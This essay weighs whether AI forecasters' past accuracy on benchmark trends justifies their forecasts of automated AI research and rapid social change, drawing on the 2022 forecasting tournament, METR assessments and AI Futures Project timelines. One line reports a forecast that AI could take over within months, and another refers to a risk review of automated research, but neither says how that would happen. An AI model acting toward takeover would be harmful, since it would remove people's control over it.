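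Two people can agree that general methods using more compute beat human ingenuity and still disagree about whether the leading AI companies are on the right path. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues for that principle in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Amodei regards as essentially the same hypothesis as his own. Yet Sutton doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. In Patel's paraphrase of the objection, a system with the core of human learning would not need specially built exercises to learn how to use a spreadsheet.

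Amodei's defence of those exercises is more informative than the principle because it could turn out to be wrong. He told Patel that GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of literary text, generalised poorly, and that models began to generalise once GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects the same to happen with reinforcement learning as developers move from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. He also dated part of this forecast, saying that, barring disasters, AI should be able to do software engineering from end to end within one or two years, which means by early 2028.

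## Whether the record supports forecasts of automated research and rapid social change

Amodei's forecast about software engineering is cautious compared with what some forecasters now expect. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the small group that wrote *AI 2027*, moved its dates sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

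Other forecasts have moved the same way. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

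Many of these people also expect society to change quickly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective. On this view, AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and the resulting feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. Those systems will then transform the world within years. Some supporters expect a century of technological progress in a decade.

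### The argument from the record

Transfer is the degree to which accuracy on one kind of question is evidence of accuracy on another. The argument from the believers' record to their new forecasts assumes that they were accurate on capability trends because they have a general ability to judge where AI is going, and that forecasting automated research and the economy uses the same ability.

If Dev found water by reading the clay, the village should ask him where to drill next. It might also ask him what a canal would cost, since he knows something about digging. But it has little reason to ask him what barley will sell for once every field has water, even though the price will depend on his wells.

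Kokotajlo's record supports the premise about general ability. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. The scenario covered five years and more than one measure, so it is better evidence than a correct guess about the next model.

Superforecasters' measured record, mostly on geopolitics, was better than that of any believer in scaling, yet they badly underestimated AI. A believer who dismisses their forecasts about AI because their skill lies elsewhere has to explain why skill at forecasting benchmarks should carry over to economics.

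### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of such questions began before ChatGPT came out. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

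| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the experts gave it almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the results as independent, and all four depended on the same progress in language models. If they count as 1.5 independent forecasts, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

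The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but companies captured 0.01 million. The experts forecast faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, but their forecasts were closer to the outcome only in AI. This suggests that their success in AI may have come from a general expectation of fast progress rather than better knowledge, although different specialists may have had different reasons.

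Across all resolved questions, experts answering within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Still, the result suggests that a correct trend forecast need not reflect deep understanding, since someone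 could make it just by extending the current trend.

### What the missing correlation can show

The tournament also asked about catastrophes by 2100, and the institute compared people's answers with their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The forecasters who scored best on the resolved questions did not lean toward either side of the dispute about AI risk, so nobody can settle it by adopting their estimate. This also undermines the common claim that the good forecasters are on one's own side.

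Short-run forecasting skill may still help with long-run questions even if it does not correlate with the size of forecasters' risk estimates. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 10%. Two skilled forecasters put it at 9% and 11%, and two poor ones at 1% and 19%. Both pairs average 10%, so skill and the size of the estimate are uncorrelated, but the skilled pair are much closer to the truth. The institute cannot detect this difference without knowing the true risk, and it has no outcomes for 2100.

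The test was also rather weak. It measured skill with 38 questions, several of them about one trend, so the accuracy scores were noisy, and noise makes real correlations look smaller. If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, but 70% of the variation in accuracy scores was noise, the measured correlation would be about 0.16. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15.

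The accuracy scores covered AI, hydrogen, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The transfer argument is about people who were right about AI, and the tournament has too few resolved questions on AI to identify them. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

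### The same tests, a few months later

Forecasting skill should carry over best to questions that closely resemble the earlier ones. In January 2026, Cotra forecast what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. She guessed 24, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. By March, she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the time horizon doubled every four months, which is roughly the recent pace, it would grow from five hours to 40 in a year, the top of her range.

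She was right that the trend would continue but underestimated its speed. *AI 2027* overestimated the speed of progress. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised that estimate to about 75%, which is within Todd's range. Errors of this size are manageable, since at 65% of the pace, two years of the scenario take about three. Its leap from automated coding to superintelligence would then fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before any allowance for slower growth in compute.

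So the record is a good guide to questions like these, though the predicted pace may be wrong by up to a factor of two. However, the tests are becoming too easy to measure new models precisely. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. With a twelvefold range, a forecast of the next score is hard to refute. METR added longer tasks in November, but the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

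### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main evidence that a feedback loop has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but no other compensation. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

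Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With other developers' models included, the answer was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The choice matters a great deal for how much AI has contributed. If AI's share applies to the extra speed, the sums are:

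| Estimate used | Overall pace | From AI, if its share is 80% | From AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Highest | 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

The AI Futures Project bases its new dates on a speed-up of 1.7, which matches the main estimate. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That forecast was far too low by the main estimate, but nearly right by the estimate that includes all developers.

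Readers can't choose between these rows by checking the evidence. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. METR's judgement has some value because it has seen more than anyone outside the company and did not expect this result. But it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

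A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger change in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out from the public report, having had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If better methods used to supply 56% of the growth, and compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve 2.8 times as fast to double the total:

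(2 − 0.44) / 0.56 ≈ 2.8

Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a 2.8-fold increase in progress requires a nearly eightfold increase in labour. Cotra raises this requirement to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

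The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on giving labour a weight of one half. With a weight of one third, the same sum would require a 22-fold speed-up. People's reports of their own productivity are also shaky evidence. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. Later tools appear to help them, but METR's method of testing this has become unreliable.

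### A forecast that failed by being too slow

The AI Futures Project, the group best known for predicting automated research, had been forecasting this quantity. Less than three months before its November update, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by then. The group was badly surprised by how fast automated research seemed to be arriving.

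That is a problem for the transfer argument, since these forecasters understood benchmark trends and still misjudged how the trends would affect research. It is a bigger problem for people who expected no speed-up. Suppose a sceptic had given the same result a probability of 1%. The likelihood ratio would still be 4 in the forecasters' favour, and someone who had given their model a 30% chance of being right over the sceptic's should now give it 63%. If the speed-up is closer to 1.3, though, neither side should find it very surprising.

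The failed model is also a doubtful source of new dates. Lifland and colleagues kept it and selected only those simulated futures that match a speed-up of 1.7. They also extended several trends directly:

| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Old model, keeping only futures that match November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
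| Extending the rise in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The futures kept in the top row are the extreme few per cent of the model's August range, and they fit November because the group selected them to. Lifland and colleagues tried to find where the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The other rows don't depend on the model, but they rely heavily on recent figures from one company, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasts.

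The group's dates have also moved a good deal. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but admitted "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to set the date. Good forecasters revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but if a date can move by more than a year in three months, readers should treat any single date as uncertain by at least that much.

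### Where AI researchers still need people

Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of activity, such as the number of experiments. People at OpenAI still choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

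AI agents are much better at some research tasks than others, according to OpenAI's figures from November. They completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Judgement seems to be the models' weakest point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A superhuman researcher would have to choose new research directions well, but reinforcement learning is hard to apply to this skill because nobody can quickly check whether a choice was wise.

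Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. For 1 September, he puts the benchmark frontier at 26.7 hours with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or the benchmark trend would predict.

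Some of this gap comes from requiring 80% success. The same agents that reach 80% only on tasks lasting minutes finish nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours. Critics also told Naam that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% are, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80%. They also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead, which nobody can check while the company keeps its data private.

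The slow growth is harder to explain away than the low level, although four months at one company is a short record. The slow growth and the failed test designs suggest that success on checkable tasks may make full automation look closer than it is. The believers' track record does little to settle how close it is, because they earned that record mostly on questions with a clear score.

### Money, work and growth

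The record is thinnest on how AI affects society. Todd's audit found that AI companies' revenue has passed most forecasts. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined had expected 4%. But he sees no large effect on employment or GDP so far.

Revenue can grow very fast without showing up in national accounts. A yearly rate of $100 billion is about 0.1% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, so it could double three times and still be under 1%. Fast revenue growth is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weak evidence about whether economic growth will speed up, which depends on how many tasks AI takes over and how quickly firms reorganise around it. Todd's median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic.

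The lack of a large effect on GDP so far is only weak evidence for the sceptics, though. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no such effect by now, and people who think automated research will arrive in 2027 had no reason to expect one in 2026. If a believer gave a large effect by now a 10% chance and a sceptic gave it 2%, the likelihood ratio of its absence, believer to sceptic, is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92, which only slightly favours the sceptic.

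Hardly any forecasts of social change have come due, so the record can't yet provide a good test of them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration. They treat technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society separately, because a forecast of one is often mistaken for a forecast of another.

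In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Some of that gap probably reflects confused answers, since rewording a question can shift the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. But the respondents clearly distinguished between machines being able to do a job and machines actually replacing the people who do it.

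Believers in scaling have given little reason to trust them more than others to predict how organizations will respond to AI. Gwern misjudged how companies would respond to larger models, and Amodei expected AI-written code to spread sooner than it did. Knowing how a model learns is of limited use in predicting what a hospital, a union or a parliament will do with it.

### Right about direction, wrong about speed?

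Williams, who calls his position responsible scepticism, thinks the believers are right about where AI is heading but may be wrong about how fast and how far it will go. He accepts that progress has been rapid and that machines could in principle match any human ability. He doubts only that research will speed up as sharply, that superintelligence will be as powerful, and that society will change as soon as believers expect. One of his general reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs exceptionally strong evidence.

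He concedes that no sceptical argument he knows is decisive. Sceptics must therefore admit that the believers might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Believers have several answers to sceptics who accept the direction of change but doubt its speed. Lifland and colleagues point out that their date doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop, because extending the recent pace with no further acceleration gives the end of 2027. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck over that period. Mowshowitz argues that people inside the companies had been saying all this publicly, and that anyone surprised by METR's report should ask why they had discounted those statements.

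The argument that an event is unlikely because events like it are rare has also worked poorly in recent years. It is probably part of why superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold. Few people expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2026, let alone to help a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

These replies are strong against someone who expects technical progress to slow down for no particular reason, but weaker as support for the rest of the superintelligence perspective. A trend in research speed is little evidence of how powerful a superintelligence could be, and even less of how soon the economy would change. The finding of no bottleneck covers one year, and Anthropic redacted the details. Williams's distinction therefore describes the evidence quite well, except that the burden of proof is now on those who expect a slowdown in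 the next step or two of technical progress.

The distinction matters less for some decisions than for others. If believers expect automated research in one year and it takes three, the difference would change what a person choosing a degree should do, but a government that needs five years to build an inspection agency would be late either way.

### Putting a number on the discount

One way to use a record without surrendering to it is to average the believers' forecast with an outside baseline:

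forecast = w × believers' probability + (1 − w) × baseline

The weight on the believers, w, is between 0 and 1. In this example, they put a 50% probability on AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Someone who gives their record no special weight puts it at 5%, an illustrative baseline. With w = 0.3, the combined probability is 0.15 + 0.035, or 18.5%. With w = 0.8, it is 0.40 + 0.01, or 41%.

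| Weight on the believers | Baseline 1% | Baseline 5% | Baseline 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.7% | 18.5% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 27.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 40.2% | 41% | 44% |

The baseline hardly matters to a reader who trusts the believers a lot, but a reader who trusts them little should focus mostly on it, since raising it from 5% to 20% adds more than ten points when w is 0.3.

The formula makes sense if w is the probability that the believers' way of reasoning is right for this question. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 11% for w = 0.3 and 36% for w = 0.8. The result then depends more on how confident the sceptics are, so this method suits a reader who thinks the sceptics have good reasons for an estimate as low as 5%.

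The believers' forecasts deserve high weight where they have a scored record on similar questions, as they do on next year's benchmarks. The forecasts deserve more weight when people with access and no stake in the answer reach the same conclusion, as METR partly did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's willingness to go further than Anthropic is a reason to take its judgment seriously.

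A forecast should get less weight the more it depends on what people will do with models rather than on what the models can do. It should also get less weight when the evidence is secret, when the forecasters share sources and friends, or when their predicted dates change sharply from one quarter to the next. A weight of about 0.8 seems reasonable for a forecast of benchmark results a year ahead, and 0.3 or less for a forecast of economic growth. Forecasts of automated research fall in between, and honest people could disagree widely about how much weight to give them.

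The sceptics' failures should also count for less. Superforecasters underestimated AI on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad, but these were roughly one mistake repeated, just as the believers' successes were roughly one success repeated. That mistake is a good reason to raise the baseline for AI capabilities, but a poor reason to ignore the same people's forecasts for wages or GDP, which nobody has yet shown to be wrong. People who mock Zitron or quote the 2.3% are picking the worst sceptical forecasts after the event, which is the reverse of survivorship bias.
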